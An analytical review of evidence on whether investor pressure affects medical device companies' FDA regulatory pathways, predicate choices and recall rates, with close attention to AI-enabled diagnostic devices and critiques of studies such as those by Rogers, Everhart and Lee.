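A company can't freely choose its regulatory pathway, because the pathway depends on the device's risk. A pacemaker needs premarket approval even if investors want a faster route, and most devices carry a moderate risk, for which the 510(k) is the normal procedure. Alshahrani makes this point and adds that the dominance of the 510(k) is not in itself a sign of weak oversight. The FDA's list doesn't record each device's risk class, so nobody can use it to work out how many companies had a real choice.

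The supply of predicates probably explains much of the rest. Only 1.5 percent of AI devices in radiology used one of the slower routes, compared with 11.2 percent in other specialties. Radiology has had AI devices on the market since 1998, so developers can usually find an earlier device to compare a new one with. Large, established companies also rely heavily on the 510(k), even though they have no venture funds pressing them for an exit. Seven big makers of imaging equipment, including GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers and Philips, hold 379 of the 1,614 authorizations. Only 61 of the 1,614 used another route, so at least 318 of the 379 were 510(k)s.

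If investors do steer companies, they probably do it earlier, when founders are deciding what to build and what to say it is for. There is some evidence that founders consider the regulator when they make these decisions. *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, quotes the chief executive of a start-up whom other start-ups had advised to avoid "regulatory-heavy pathways as much as possible." One innovator interviewed for *Navigating Medical Device Certification* was deliberately keeping a product in the lowest risk class under Europe's rules, and a consultant described companies removing features so that the rules wouldn't apply. These people were worried about time and expense, as their investors would be, but they didn't say that investors had told them to do it.

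The closest thing to a direct test of funding's role looks at companies' evidence in general, not their choice of regulatory pathway. In *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups*, Day, Shah and colleagues (2022) scored 224 venture-backed US companies by adding up each company's clinical trials and FDA filings. The median score was 1, and 44 percent scored zero. They report no correlation between score and total funding raised, with an r² of 0.08, which means that differences in funding account for 8 percent of the differences in score.

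"No correlation" is a little too strong. With 224 companies, an r² of 0.08 is weak but unlikely to be chance, unless a few extreme companies produced it. Either way, investors evidently put large sums into companies with very little clinical evidence. Some of the researchers worked at Rock Health, a venture fund that also maintains the funding database, so the criticism came partly from within the industry.

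Marshall, Yurkovic and colleagues (2023) object in *A Narrow Definition of Clinical Robustness* that the score misses a lot of good evidence. Many digital health companies sell services that the FDA doesn't regulate, and some publish careful research without listing it in the government's trial registry. The objection is fair, although Marshall and colleagues have an obvious interest. They work for one such company, Included Health, and cite its randomized trial of ways to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions.

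A worse problem for our purposes is that the score counts every filing equally. A company with two 510(k)s gets more points for its filings than a company with one premarket approval. A trial that shows a product doesn't work earns the same point as one that shows it does. And because every company in the sample had venture funding, we can't learn from the study what the same companies would have done with more patient investors.

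### Theranos

Theranos is the best-known example of a well-funded company choosing a route with less review. It offered most of its blood tests as laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The FDA generally didn't review these tests before patients received them. The Conversation's *How Theranos' faulty blood tests got to market* reports that Theranos also treated its tiny blood container as a Class I device and shipped it for two years without clearance. In 2015 the FDA concluded that the container belonged in Class II.

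Theranos did submit one test for 510(k) clearance. According to *K143236 Theranos Herpes Simplex Virus-1 IgG Assay*, 510k Database's copy of the FDA record, the company applied in November 2014 and received clearance 232 days later. Grens, in *FDA OKs Herpes Blood Test*, notes that this review was voluntary. The founder, Elizabeth Holmes, promoted the clearance, telling Parloff (2015), a reporter at *Fortune*, "We don't know of a higher bar" for reviewing the system's performance. So a company that avoids review for most of its products may still want it for one, because clearance reassures customers and investors.

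Venture capital doesn't explain the Theranos case very well. Some early money came from venture investors such as Draper Fisher Jurvetson, but court filings showed that the largest later investments came from rich families and individuals, including the Waltons, the DeVoses and Rupert Murdoch. They had no ten-year fund to wind up. Holmes also held nearly all the votes, so no investor could have made her choose one regulatory route over another. The case is better evidence of what goes wrong under founder control. People invested hundreds of millions of dollars without insisting on an independent check of the tests.

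Duhaime-Ross (2015), in *Theranos isn’t the only diagnostics company exploiting regulatory loopholes*, named three companies besides Theranos that used this route to sell cancer tests. Using it was generally legal. The fraud indictment of Holmes and her deputy contained no charge under the law that governs medical devices, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's case summary, *United States v. Elizabeth Holmes and Ramesh Balwani* (2023).

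### Is the easier route less safe?

None of this matters much for patients if the lighter review works as well as the heavier one. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) makes the best case that it sometimes does. The FDA occasionally moves a whole type of device into a lower class with lighter rules. Rogers compared the types that moved with similar types that didn't, before and after each change.

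Twelve of these changes moved a device type from Class III to Class II, which let makers use a 510(k) instead of premarket approval. Patent filings and new device submissions rose by 140 to 315 percent compared with the other types. A typical device type attracted about one brand-new company every ten years before the change and about seven every ten years afterwards. The companies with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by roughly 850 percent, and the most experienced by about 50 percent. This is good evidence that the cost of review determines which products small companies bring to market, whoever is funding them.

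Reports of serious harm didn't change consistently after these moves, although Rogers's preferred estimate suggests a meaningful rise in hospitalizations. With only twelve moves to study, the analysis could easily miss a moderate increase in harm.

More surprisingly, after devices moved from Class II to Class I and makers no longer needed a 510(k), reported hospitalizations fell by 61 to 71 percent. Deaths appeared to fall too, though they were rare to begin with. Rogers thinks this was mainly because makers lost a legal defense when the rules were removed, so they had to worry more about lawsuits. Large companies, which have more to lose in court, improved the most.

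Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, doubts that the data can support this. Rogers counts harm using MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems, which began to include reports from hospitals and other users in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996. Many of the moves from Class II to Class I happened soon afterwards.

Suppose two types of device each have one report a year while only hospitals' reports are counted. Once manufacturers' reports are counted too, the totals are 4 a year for the first type and 10 for the second. If the FDA deregulated the first type at about that time, deregulation would appear to have cut injuries by 60 percent, even though the only change was in whose reports were counted. Similar trends beforehand are weak evidence that the two types are comparable, because the early counts were so low that almost any two types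 would have looked alike.

Fiedler was commenting on an earlier draft, and Rogers has since added several checks. For the 15 deregulated device types that could be matched to insurance claims, serious events per procedure also declined. This accounts for changes in how often doctors used the devices, but not in who reported problems. A later round of deregulation, in 2015, provides better evidence on reporting. Those makers had no legal defense left to lose, and Rogers found no improvement in safety. If companies simply stopped reporting problems once a device was deregulated, reports should have fallen then too. This still doesn't settle what happened in the 1990s, when the database was changing.

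The public database, MAUDE, is also incomplete. It received 8.2 million reports between 1999 and 2019, while a separate FDA program took in 5.8 million without making them public (Cunningham and Kao, 2024). The unpublished reports concerned only 102 types of device, including surgical staplers, so most comparisons may be unaffected. For those 102 types, though, a low public count is very weak evidence of safety.

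Even if Rogers is right that lighter rules were associated with better safety, this held only for device types that had been around for a long time, about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II and 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. Before that, companies and regulators are still learning how a device fails. The AI category for stroke alerts dates only from 2018, though it already includes 85 later devices. Categories like this are very young by that standard, and Rogers didn't study them.

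Some evidence suggests that testing newer and riskier devices is worth the expense and delay. Makower and colleagues argued that Europe approved devices sooner with no sign of harm to patients. But Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the US and European systems and found signs that doctors and patients learned something valuable from the stricter US tests. In their model, which weighs that benefit against higher costs and delay, US requirements were about right and Europe would have gained from more testing.

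### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have linked the age of a venture fund, or the number of rounds a company has raised, to the regulatory route its device took. *Digital Innovation in a Regulated Industry* (Foroughi and Stern, 2018), a preliminary draft, comes closest. It covers more than 35,000 devices that reached the US market between 2002 and 2016. Companies with venture funding were more likely to produce devices that use software, but only if they already had relevant experience or were based near others who did. The draft does not test whether investors influenced the regulatory route.

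Fund age would allow a much better test. The FDA publishes the company, device type, route and date for each authorization, and commercial databases record which funds invested in a company and when those funds began. A researcher could use Barrot's method to test whether the companies a fund backs late in its term use the De Novo and premarket approval routes less often than those the same fund backs early. Corporate investors and evergreen funds would be a useful check because they have no deadline and so should not show this pattern.

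The effect should appear in investments a fund makes after roughly its third year. According to Citeline's *START-UP's 2012 Medical Device Census*, the median life of a venture-backed device company was about seven years. A fund that invests in its third year would therefore reach the end of its term around when a typical company is ready to sell, and any company it backs later would need to be ready sooner than usual.

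A simple version of this test could not distinguish steering from selection, because an older fund might just choose companies that were already planning a 510(k). A researcher could separate the two by comparing what a company described in its patents when it raised the money with what it later asked the FDA to let it sell. For example, a company might patent a patch that predicts heart attacks, then seek clearance for one that only records the heartbeat. If this kind of change is more common when the fund is near the end of its term, investors are probably steering some companies. The researcher would also need to follow companies that gave up before applying, since they never appear in the FDA's records.

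The slower routes are so rare that the sample would have to be large. Suppose 4 percent of devices backed by young funds use them, compared with 2 percent of those backed by old funds. In a sample of 500 devices, split evenly between the two groups, that would be about ten devices and five, a difference that could easily be luck. In a sample of 2,000, it would be 40 and 20, which would be fairly convincing. If there aren't enough venture-backed devices for that, the researcher could ask whether each 510(k) included any data from patients, which varies more and is closer to what we care about.

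## Does building on earlier devices carry their faults forward?

When the FDA reviews a 510(k), it compares the new device with its predicate, but not with the device that the predicate was itself compared with. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that equivalence shows only that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If an early device had a fault that nobody noticed, a series of later devices could therefore pass the same test with the same fault.

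### How a company picks a predicate

The company proposes a predicate and the FDA decides whether to accept it. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), most companies probably start by searching the agency's public database for similar products. They can then read the published summaries and keep the devices that their own product could be substantially equivalent to. The FDA calls these "valid" predicates. A company can choose any one of them, or several if, for example, it wants to combine features from two earlier devices.

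A company in a hurry has reason to choose as its predicate the earlier device most like its own product, because fewer differences mean fewer tests. It has less reason to care about that device's safety record. The law excludes a device only if the FDA took it off the market or a court found that it broke certain rules. Companies start almost all recalls themselves, so a recalled device can usually still be used as a predicate, even after a Class I recall, the most serious kind.

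After the FDA clears the new device, other companies can use it as a predicate for their own. Suppose each device keeps 80 percent of its predicate's features, and which features change is random. After five steps, the newest device shares only about a third of its features with the first, even though each reviewer saw only a modest change. Performance can also decline gradually. If a diagnostic tool is right 95 percent of the time, and each successor is two percentage points less accurate but is tested in a study too small to detect the difference, the fifth successor is right only 85 percent of the time.

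Some chains start from devices with very little public evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified 11 meshes that each appear in the chains of more than 100 later devices. Two of the 11 were on sale before the 1976 law, so the FDA's website has no information about their safety. Six others were missing the required summary. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned bench tests but gave no results, and none included clinical data. The FDA may have seen evidence it did not publish, but surgeons choosing a mesh could not see that evidence.

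### From a breast scan to a heart scan

Three AI products, QuantX, EchoGo Pro and Koios DS for Breast, show how far a chain of predicate devices can move in two steps. The dates and predicates come from FDA records that the software company Innolitics republishes on its page for each product.

| Device | Authorized | What it helps doctors assess | Predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuantX | July 2017, De Novo | Breast abnormalities on MRI scans | None |
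| Koios DS for Breast | July 2019, 510(k) | Breast lesions on ultrasound | QuantX and another breast tool, ClearView cCAD |
| EchoGo Pro | December 2020, 510(k) | Coronary artery disease on ultrasound of the heart under stress | Koios DS for Breast |

Ultromics, which makes EchoGo Pro, acknowledged that its product and its predicate deal with different diseases. But it described their purpose broadly enough to cover both, saying that each helps a trained physician by analyzing features of an ultrasound image and sorting the result into a category. The summary concludes that EchoGo Pro is "as safe and effective as the Koios DS For Breast device."

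Part of the evidence for this was that EchoGo Pro had an accuracy score of 0.927 on heart disease, while Koios had scored 0.882 on breast cancer. The score is the chance that, given one patient with the disease and one without, the software rates the sick patient as more likely to have it. The comparison is very weak evidence, because one disease may be easier to detect than the other.

However, Ultromics ran a study in which physicians read heart scans with and without the software. They were more accurate with it and agreed with each other more often. On its own, the software caught 84 percent of the patients with significant disease. So the product had been tested when it reached the market through the 510(k). Ultromics had also built its software for heart scans, so a bug in the Koios program would not have carried over to EchoGo Pro the way a weak material might carry over from one implant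 to the next.

EchoGo Pro did inherit test requirements written for another disease. Its legal category is diagnostic software "for lesions suspicious of cancer", and the rules for that category require a study of whether the software helps physicians read images. A reviewer who started from heart disease might have asked for different evidence, such as whether patients did better.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the ancestry of 98 AI tools that detect, diagnose or triage disease on medical images. The 25 that help with diagnosis all descend from either QuantX or OsteoDetect, which looks for broken bones. Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms, used OsteoDetect as its predicate, and eight breast cancer tools then used Transpara as theirs.

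Youssef and colleagues report no such mismatches among the 67 triage tools, which move urgent scans to the front of a doctor's queue. This seems too generous. All 67 descend from ContaCT, the stroke-alert software that opened the category in 2018, but by the researchers' own count only 31 analyze brain scans. One of the others, cmTriage, sorts mammograms, and its FDA summary lists ContaCT as the predicate.

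### Do recalls follow the chain?

A change in purpose along a chain of devices doesn't prove that the chain is dangerous. Two studies published in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2023 looked at recalls instead.

*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) covers 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) pathway between 2003 and 2018. Of these, 4,007 (11.4 percent) had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. On average, a device cited 2.6 predicates, the newest 3.6 years old and the oldest 7.4. The table gives the main associations. A standard deviation is a typical amount by which devices differ from the average.

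| Characteristic of the predicates | Change in the chance of recall (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more recalls still open, compared with none | +9.31 | 2.84 to 15.77 |
| One standard deviation more predicates | +1.25 | 0.62 to 1.87 |
| Newest predicate older by one standard deviation | −0.78 | −1.29 to −0.30 |

The first result is large, a rise in the chance of a recall from about 11 percent to about 21 percent. But only about 280 devices (0.8 percent) had predicates with that many open recalls. Even if the predicates caused the whole difference, they would account for only about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices. Everhart and colleagues also measured how much each device differed from its predicates, which is the closest they come to testing for drift, but their main findings include no link between that and recalls.

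Devices were slightly less likely to be recalled when their newest predicate was older, perhaps because faults in a product have had time to show up after years of sales.

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kadakia and colleagues studied Class I recalls, the most serious kind. They found 156 devices with 510(k) clearance that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021, and could identify predicates for 127 of them. Of those 127, 56 (44.1 percent) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices, and 50 of those 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

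The 44 percent is hard to interpret alone, because recalled predicates might be just as common among devices that never had a problem. So Kadakia and colleagues also compared devices whose predicates had Class I recalls with devices based on matched predicates. Those with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later, with a margin of error from 3.6 to 11.4.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* put the chance of a Class I recall within nine years at 0.9 percent for 510(k) devices. If that were also the risk for the matched devices, a recalled predicate would raise it to nearly 6 percent. A recalled predicate is therefore a serious warning about a device, but about 94 in 100 such devices would still avoid a Class I recall over that period.

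The National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* quotes the FDA's response that fewer than 150 recalls in five years should be weighed against the more than 120,000 devices that have gone through the pathway. This is unfair to the critics because it compares five years of recalls with about 40 years of clearances, at the current rate of just over 3,000 a year. The response also doesn't address the sixfold difference.

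### What the recall studies leave open

Both studies show that predicates help predict recalls, but it is much less clear whether a bad predicate causes them. Some kinds of device, such as infusion pumps, are hard to make safely, so a new pump and its predicate may both be recalled without sharing a fault. A company may also use its own earlier product as a predicate, in which case the same badly run factory could cause both recalls. Matching similar devices removes some of the effect of these other causes, but probably not all of it.

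Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, reports further objections from Eric Henry, a regulatory adviser at the law firm King & Spalding. Henry notes that a recall may be a small correction, which is a reasonable complaint about the Everhart study but a weaker one about a study limited to Class I recalls. He also points out that a maker may change a device after clearance and cause a problem that later devices based on it never had, and that a company choosing a predicate can't take into account a recall that hasn't happened yet.

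Researchers could settle much of this by reading why each maker recalled its device, because a simple count of recalls doesn't separate inherited faults from new ones. If a catheter and its predicate both break at the tip because of the same material, the fault probably came from the predicate. If the predicate had a cracked tip and the new catheter had a misprinted label, the label error didn't come from the predicate.

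Everhart and colleagues may also have misidentified some predicates, because they used an algorithm to pull device numbers out of the FDA's public documents. *Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance* (2023), a letter to *JAMA*, raised the study's reliance on this algorithm as a concern. A summary may also mention "reference devices", which support a test method but aren't predicates. An algorithm that confused the two would give complicated devices too many predicates. If complicated devices also have more recalls, the extra predicates would seem to predict recalls. Random mistakes are less worrying, since they usually make a real association look weaker.

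### Young predicates for AI

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the devices were based directly on predicates without any AI. In radiology and hematology, some chains went back to 2001 before they reached a predicate that used AI. The AI's task also changed often along the chain, especially in radiology. But only a few recalls might have involved the AI, so there was little sign yet that these chains were spreading faulty software.

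More recent chains look different. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) identified the main predicate for 155 of the 159 devices that the agency authorized through the 510(k) in 2024. The median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years. Of the 141 different predicates, 91 (64.5 percent) used AI, and their median time on the market was 1.9 years. All but four of the 141 had also come through the 510(k).

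A new predicate is more likely to have modern security features, and a company that compares its AI with other AI at least has to answer relevant questions. But a new predicate may have faults that no one has discovered yet. If a certain kind of error takes three years to appear, more than half of these devices reached the market before anyone could have seen it in their predicate. AI recalls may be low partly because the products are new.

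Almarie and colleagues also found that only 14 of the 141 predicates served more than one device. They counted only devices from 2024, though, so the figure may understate how much harm a single bad predicate can do. Transpara, for example, gained its eight followers over several years.

### What the FDA has done about it

In 2018 the FDA considered publishing a list of devices that had relied on predicates more than ten years old, to inform the public and encourage companies to offer patients the latest improvements. After public comments, it dropped the focus on age, concluding that an old implant may have a long record of safe use, while a recent predicate may be better for software. The results on age from Everhart and colleagues suggest that dropping this focus was sensible.

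The draft guidance of September 2023 instead recommends that a company choose a predicate that:

- reached the market on the basis of well-established test methods;
- has performed as expected since then, judging by reports of injuries and malfunctions;
- has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use;
- has had no recall because of its design.

If no valid predicate meets these conditions, the company should explain how its own device deals with the problem. It should also describe its choice in the public summary. None of this is binding, and the document was still a draft when the FDA drew up its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which put it on an "Under Construction" list and not among the guidance the agency planned to finish that year.

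A binding rule would need a new law, according to Joseph Ross, a Yale professor quoted by Medical Xpress (2023). Such a rule would delay some companies, because a company that lost its only valid predicate would probably have to file a De Novo request. For AI devices in 2024, the median De Novo request took 372 days, compared with 151 for a 510(k). That difference of about seven months could matter a great deal to a fund near the end of its term.

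### Do investors affect the choice?

That delay gives investors a motive to accept a predicate with a poor record, but there is no direct evidence that they do. Neither of the *JAMA* studies compared companies by how they were funded. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* suggests, only as an idea for further study, that investor pressure might help explain recalls by publicly traded companies.

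Investors also have a reason to object to a bad predicate, because a large manufacturer thinking of buying the company can easily look up the predicate's recalls and may offer less. Everhart and colleagues found that 93.9 percent of the devices they studied had no predicate with an open recall, so investors can't have pushed most companies into using one.

To find out about the rest, a researcher would need to know which predicates each company turned down. The FDA's databases show which devices of the same type were available when the company applied, and which had open recalls. The researcher could then add the age of each company's fund, as in the proposed test of regulatory routes. Suppose 10 of the 100 available predicates have open recalls. If companies with young funds choose a predicate with an open recall 8 percent of the time, and companies with old funds do so 15 percent of the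 time, the deadline is probably affecting the choice.

The researcher would have to include all kinds of devices because there are too few AI products. If 6 percent of the AI devices cleared in 2024 had a predicate with an open recall, that would be only about ten devices. Pre-submission letters and board minutes would be more useful because they could show who suggested the predicate and what the alternatives were, but companies rarely publish either.

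## Are devices from investor-pressed firms recalled more often?

Publicly traded companies recall their AI-enabled medical devices far more often than private companies do. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a short 2025 study by Lee, Kramer and colleagues, found this difference and suggested that investor pressure might be the reason. But most venture-backed companies are private, and publicly traded companies differ from private ones in several other ways that affect recalls.

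### What the study counted

Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for each of the 950 AI devices on the agency's list. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. Publicly traded companies made 53.2 percent of the devices but had 91.8 percent of the recall events. They had about 167 events across 505 devices, while private companies had 15 across 445, so public companies had roughly ten times as many events per device.

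The size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts. The table works out three versions from the published figures.

| | Publicly traded companies | Private companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall events per 100 devices | 33 | 3.4 | 10 |
| Recalled units per device on the list | 3,470 | 52 | 67 |
| Devices with at least one recall | about 10% | about 2% | about 5 |

The last row is an estimate from Lee and colleagues, who report an odds ratio of 5.9 (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6) for whether a device had any recall. The odds are the number of devices with a recall divided by the number without one. If 60 devices had recalls, an odds ratio of 5.9 means that publicly traded companies made about 51 or 52 of them. This calculation ignores the study's adjustments for medical specialty, clearance before 2020, and clinical validation (testing on patients or patient data).

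The odds ratio is the fairest of these measures, because a device with ten recalls counts only once. The 182 events include every pairing of a recall number with a device. *The Regulation of Medical AI* (Stern, 2022) explains that a fault in one piece of software can trigger a recall of every device that runs it, so a company that uses the same program in six scanners could have six events from one mistake. The recalled AI devices had an average of 3.0 events each, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so a few devices had a great many.

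Publicly traded companies accounted for 92 percent of the recalls and 53 percent of the devices. Healthcare Brew (2025) misreported these figures as the recall rates of publicly traded and private companies.

Lee and colleagues also found that 79 of the 182 recall events (43.4 percent) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, which inflates that figure. A calculation that allows for this still shows recalls concentrated early, with about 3.4 percent of devices first recalled in their first year on the market, 3.1 percent over the next two years, and 1.7 percent over the two years after that. Longer testing might have caught some of these early faults, so the timing is consistent with companies launching too soon, but it doesn't show that investors are the reason.

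AI devices as a whole don't seem to be recalled unusually often. Stern found that 4.4 percent of devices the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2020 were recalled within two years, compared with 7.3 percent of those containing software and 4.0 percent of those using AI. The AI figure is based on only 126 devices, 5 of which were recalled.

### Where the venture-backed companies are

Tinglong Dai, a researcher on the 2025 study, told Healthcare Brew that he had expected publicly traded companies to do better because they "probably have better risk management." He suggested that their investors want new AI devices cleared every year and that this pressure "might have contributed to the recalls."

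The researchers recorded what kind of company made each device but didn't measure investor pressure, so we can learn little about venture funds from their data. BCG's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Stake a Claim on Medtech* counts 387 AI companies that have raised $14 billion from venture investors since 2010, and reports that at least 58 of the companies it tracked had reached a payout. Most of the others are probably still private, if they have survived. If a fund's deadline led to recalls, we would expect them in the private group, which had 15 recall events on 445 devices.

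That is weak evidence against the idea that venture money causes recalls, and the study can't settle the question. The private group also includes companies that never took venture money, and a young company may sell too few units for anyone to notice a fault. If a large manufacturer buys the company, a later recall may be counted as the buyer's.

The smaller publicly traded companies are the most interesting group because many of them probably had venture backing until recently and may need to raise more money soon. Among their recalled devices, 96.9 percent had no reported clinical validation, compared with 77.7 percent for established publicly traded companies and 40 percent for private ones. These percentages cover only recalled devices, so they are not enough to support Healthcare Dive's conclusion that publicly traded companies validate fewer of their devices. A company whose recalled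 devices were not validated could still have validated most of the devices it sells.

The percentages may be shares of the 182 recall events rather than of devices, because only 60 devices had recalls and no fraction with a denominator of 60 or less rounds to 77.7 percent. If so, one untested product with a long series of recalls could account for much of the 96.9 percent.

Dai told Healthcare Dive that the difference between publicly traded companies and others "fundamentally has something to do with the 510(k) clearance pathway." That is hard to accept, because nearly all AI devices used that pathway, whoever made them. A lack of validation can't easily explain the difference either, since the odds ratio of 5.9 is already adjusted for it. If investors do cause extra recalls at publicly traded companies, they probably do so through something else, such as rushed software engineering.

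### Scanners, sales and time

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices until August 2024. Of the 239 that combined software with hardware, such as scanners, 29 (12.1 percent) had a recall, compared with 14 (2.1 percent) of the 664 that were software alone. After adjusting for other differences, the combined devices were about four and a half times as likely to have their first recall at any given time (hazard ratio 4.45, margin of error 1.92 to 10.66).

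Large publicly traded manufacturers make many of the scanners, and Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware. Figures from Ren and colleagues show roughly how much this could matter. Suppose publicly traded companies made 53.2 percent of the 903 devices, including all 239 with hardware, and that ownership itself made no difference. About 7.1 percent of their devices would be recalled, against 2.1 percent of private companies' devices, an odds ratio of about 3.5. So hardware alone probably can't produce a ratio of 5.9, but 3.5 is well within the margin of error in the study by Lee and colleagues.

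AI devices seem to be recalled more often because of software design than because of broken parts. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, looked at the causes that companies gave for 162 recalls of AI devices. Software design accounted for 68 (42 percent) and the design of the device for 13, while companies were still investigating another 37. A scanner's software has to run the machine as well as process the image, which may give it more ways to fail.

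Sales also affect whether a fault is discovered. Suppose two programs have the same fault, which makes each misread one scan in 50,000. A start-up's program reads 10,000 scans a year, so the fault will appear about once in five years, and the hospital may put it down to bad luck. A large manufacturer's program reads a million scans a year, so it will make the same mistake about 20 times a year. Only the large manufacturer is likely to discover the fault and recall the product. Recall sizes suggest that publicly traded companies do sell more units than private ones. Their recalls covered about 10,500 units on average, compared with about 1,500 for private companies.

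Older products have also had more time to fail. The Lee study adjusts for time only crudely, grouping a device cleared in January 2020 with one cleared in the summer of 2024. It puts the share of devices recalled at 3.4 percent within one year and 8.2 percent within five. If publicly traded companies' devices had been on sale longer, that could explain part of the gap.

Some corrections never enter the recall database, because under FDA rules a correction counts as a recall only if the product breaks the law in a way that could lead the agency to take legal action. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they missed software updates that companies didn't label as recalls. A start-up that sells only software can often send every customer a new version overnight. A manufacturer that has to send engineers to hundreds of hospitals will find it much harder to avoid calling the repair a recall, and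 it probably has a department that knows the reporting rules.

None of these differences has to be very large. Three independent factors that each raised the odds of a recall by 80 percent would together raise them almost sixfold, enough to explain the whole reported gap.

The margin of error is probably also too narrow. The study's model appears to treat each device as separate evidence, but ten devices from one manufacturer may share the same software, factory and managers. Across the device industry, recalls tend to cluster by manufacturer. 24x7 Magazine reports that 152 companies accounted for the 251 US device recalls in the second quarter of 2025, and that six had between five and nine each. A few manufacturers with many recalls could therefore make publicly traded companies as a group look worse than they are.

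Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa (2026) found in *PROACTIVE-AI* that the maker's name was one of the three most useful facts for predicting which AI devices had a recall. This seems to support the idea that devices from investor-pressed firms are recalled more often. But the records for recalled and other devices came from different sources with different formats, and the researchers used a language model to fill in missing entries, mostly for the recalled devices. Their program may therefore have partly learned to tell the two sets of records apart.

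Researchers could avoid many of these problems by comparing a company's recalls per unit in use, for similar products, before and after it goes public. If the rate rose, new pressure from shareholders would be a much more plausible explanation, although the company might also have become more careful about reporting.

### Does clinical testing prevent recalls?

If investors make devices less safe, the most obvious way is by discouraging tests on patients. Lee and colleagues found that devices without clinical validation had higher odds of being recalled (odds ratio 2.8, interval 1.6 to 4.7). The simple counts from Ren and colleagues look similar.

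| Clinical study | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Most of this threefold difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other device characteristics, including whether the device had hardware. In their model, a typical scanner with no reported safety problems had a 3.7 percent chance of a recall in its first year if its maker had reported a clinical study, and a 4.9 percent chance if there was no study. For devices with missing information, the hazard ratio was 1.39, with a margin of error from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect.

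Ren and colleagues still describe missing information as one of the most significant factors. They count a factor as raising the risk if the model gives at least an 80 percent chance that it does, which is much more lenient than the usual standard.

On the other hand, their model may understate the value of testing. It shrinks weak associations toward zero to limit the influence of chance, since the data cover only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 characteristics. It also adjusts for problems that doctors and manufacturers reported after a device went on sale. Suppose a company skips a clinical study, doctors then report that the device gives wrong answers, and the company recalls it. The missing study may have caused the recall, but the model will assign much of the extra risk to the doctors' reports. The true effect may well lie between the threefold difference in the counts and the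 much smaller one in the model.

Even the larger estimate gives investors only a modest reason to pay for a clinical study. If the whole difference were due to testing, studies would prevent recalls of about 5 devices in 100 over the period that Ren and colleagues examined. A recall may also involve only a software update.

### Debt, family owners and corporate investors

Research on other kinds of company gives more support to the idea that owners affect recalls. *Beneficial, Harmful, or Both?* (Bendig, Hensellek and Schulte, 2023) summarizes several earlier studies, which found more recalls at companies that relied more on debt and at companies that bought back their own shares while cutting research and marketing. Companies had fewer recalls when managers or a founding family owned more of the shares.

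This is roughly what we would expect if financial pressure makes products less safe. A company has to repay its debts on schedule, and one that buys back its own shares while cutting research may be more worried about this year's share price than about its products in five years. A family that plans to keep the business for decades has more to lose from a damaged reputation. But none of these owners or lenders is a venture fund, and the pressure to repay a loan differs from the pressure to sell a company or take it public.

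Bendig and colleagues studied corporate investors. They followed 75 large US companies under FDA regulation from 2009 to 2017 and collected all their drug recalls in the two more serious classes. They compared the number of venture deals a company made in one year with its chance of having at least one recall the next year.

A company's chance of a recall rose with its first few venture deals and then fell as it made more. Bendig and colleagues think that a company new to venture investing diverts managers and engineers from its own products to find start-ups and learn from them. A company that makes many deals develops routines for this work and begins to benefit from what it learns. When markets were changing quickly, companies had to make more deals before their recall risk fell.

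These are recalls by the investing companies, so we can't use them to judge whether corporate money makes a start-up's products safer. The explanation is about distraction, which could affect a company even with very patient shareholders. The study also largely compares different companies, so the frequent investors may have been better run to begin with.

### When a recall is a good sign

A recall requires a fault, someone who notices it, and a company that decides to act. Recall counts show whose devices have more faults only if companies are about equally likely to notice faults and act on them.

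Suppose two companies each sell 100 kinds of device, and 10 of each company's kinds have a serious fault. The first company follows up every complaint, finds 8 of the faults and recalls those devices. The second ignores most complaints and recalls only 2. The first company's recall rate is four times as high, but it has left 2 faulty kinds in use, compared with 8 for the second.

Chen and colleagues note that companies can be slow to start a recall, citing Philips's sleep apnea machines as an example. Delaying a recall makes a company's record look better until the company announces it.

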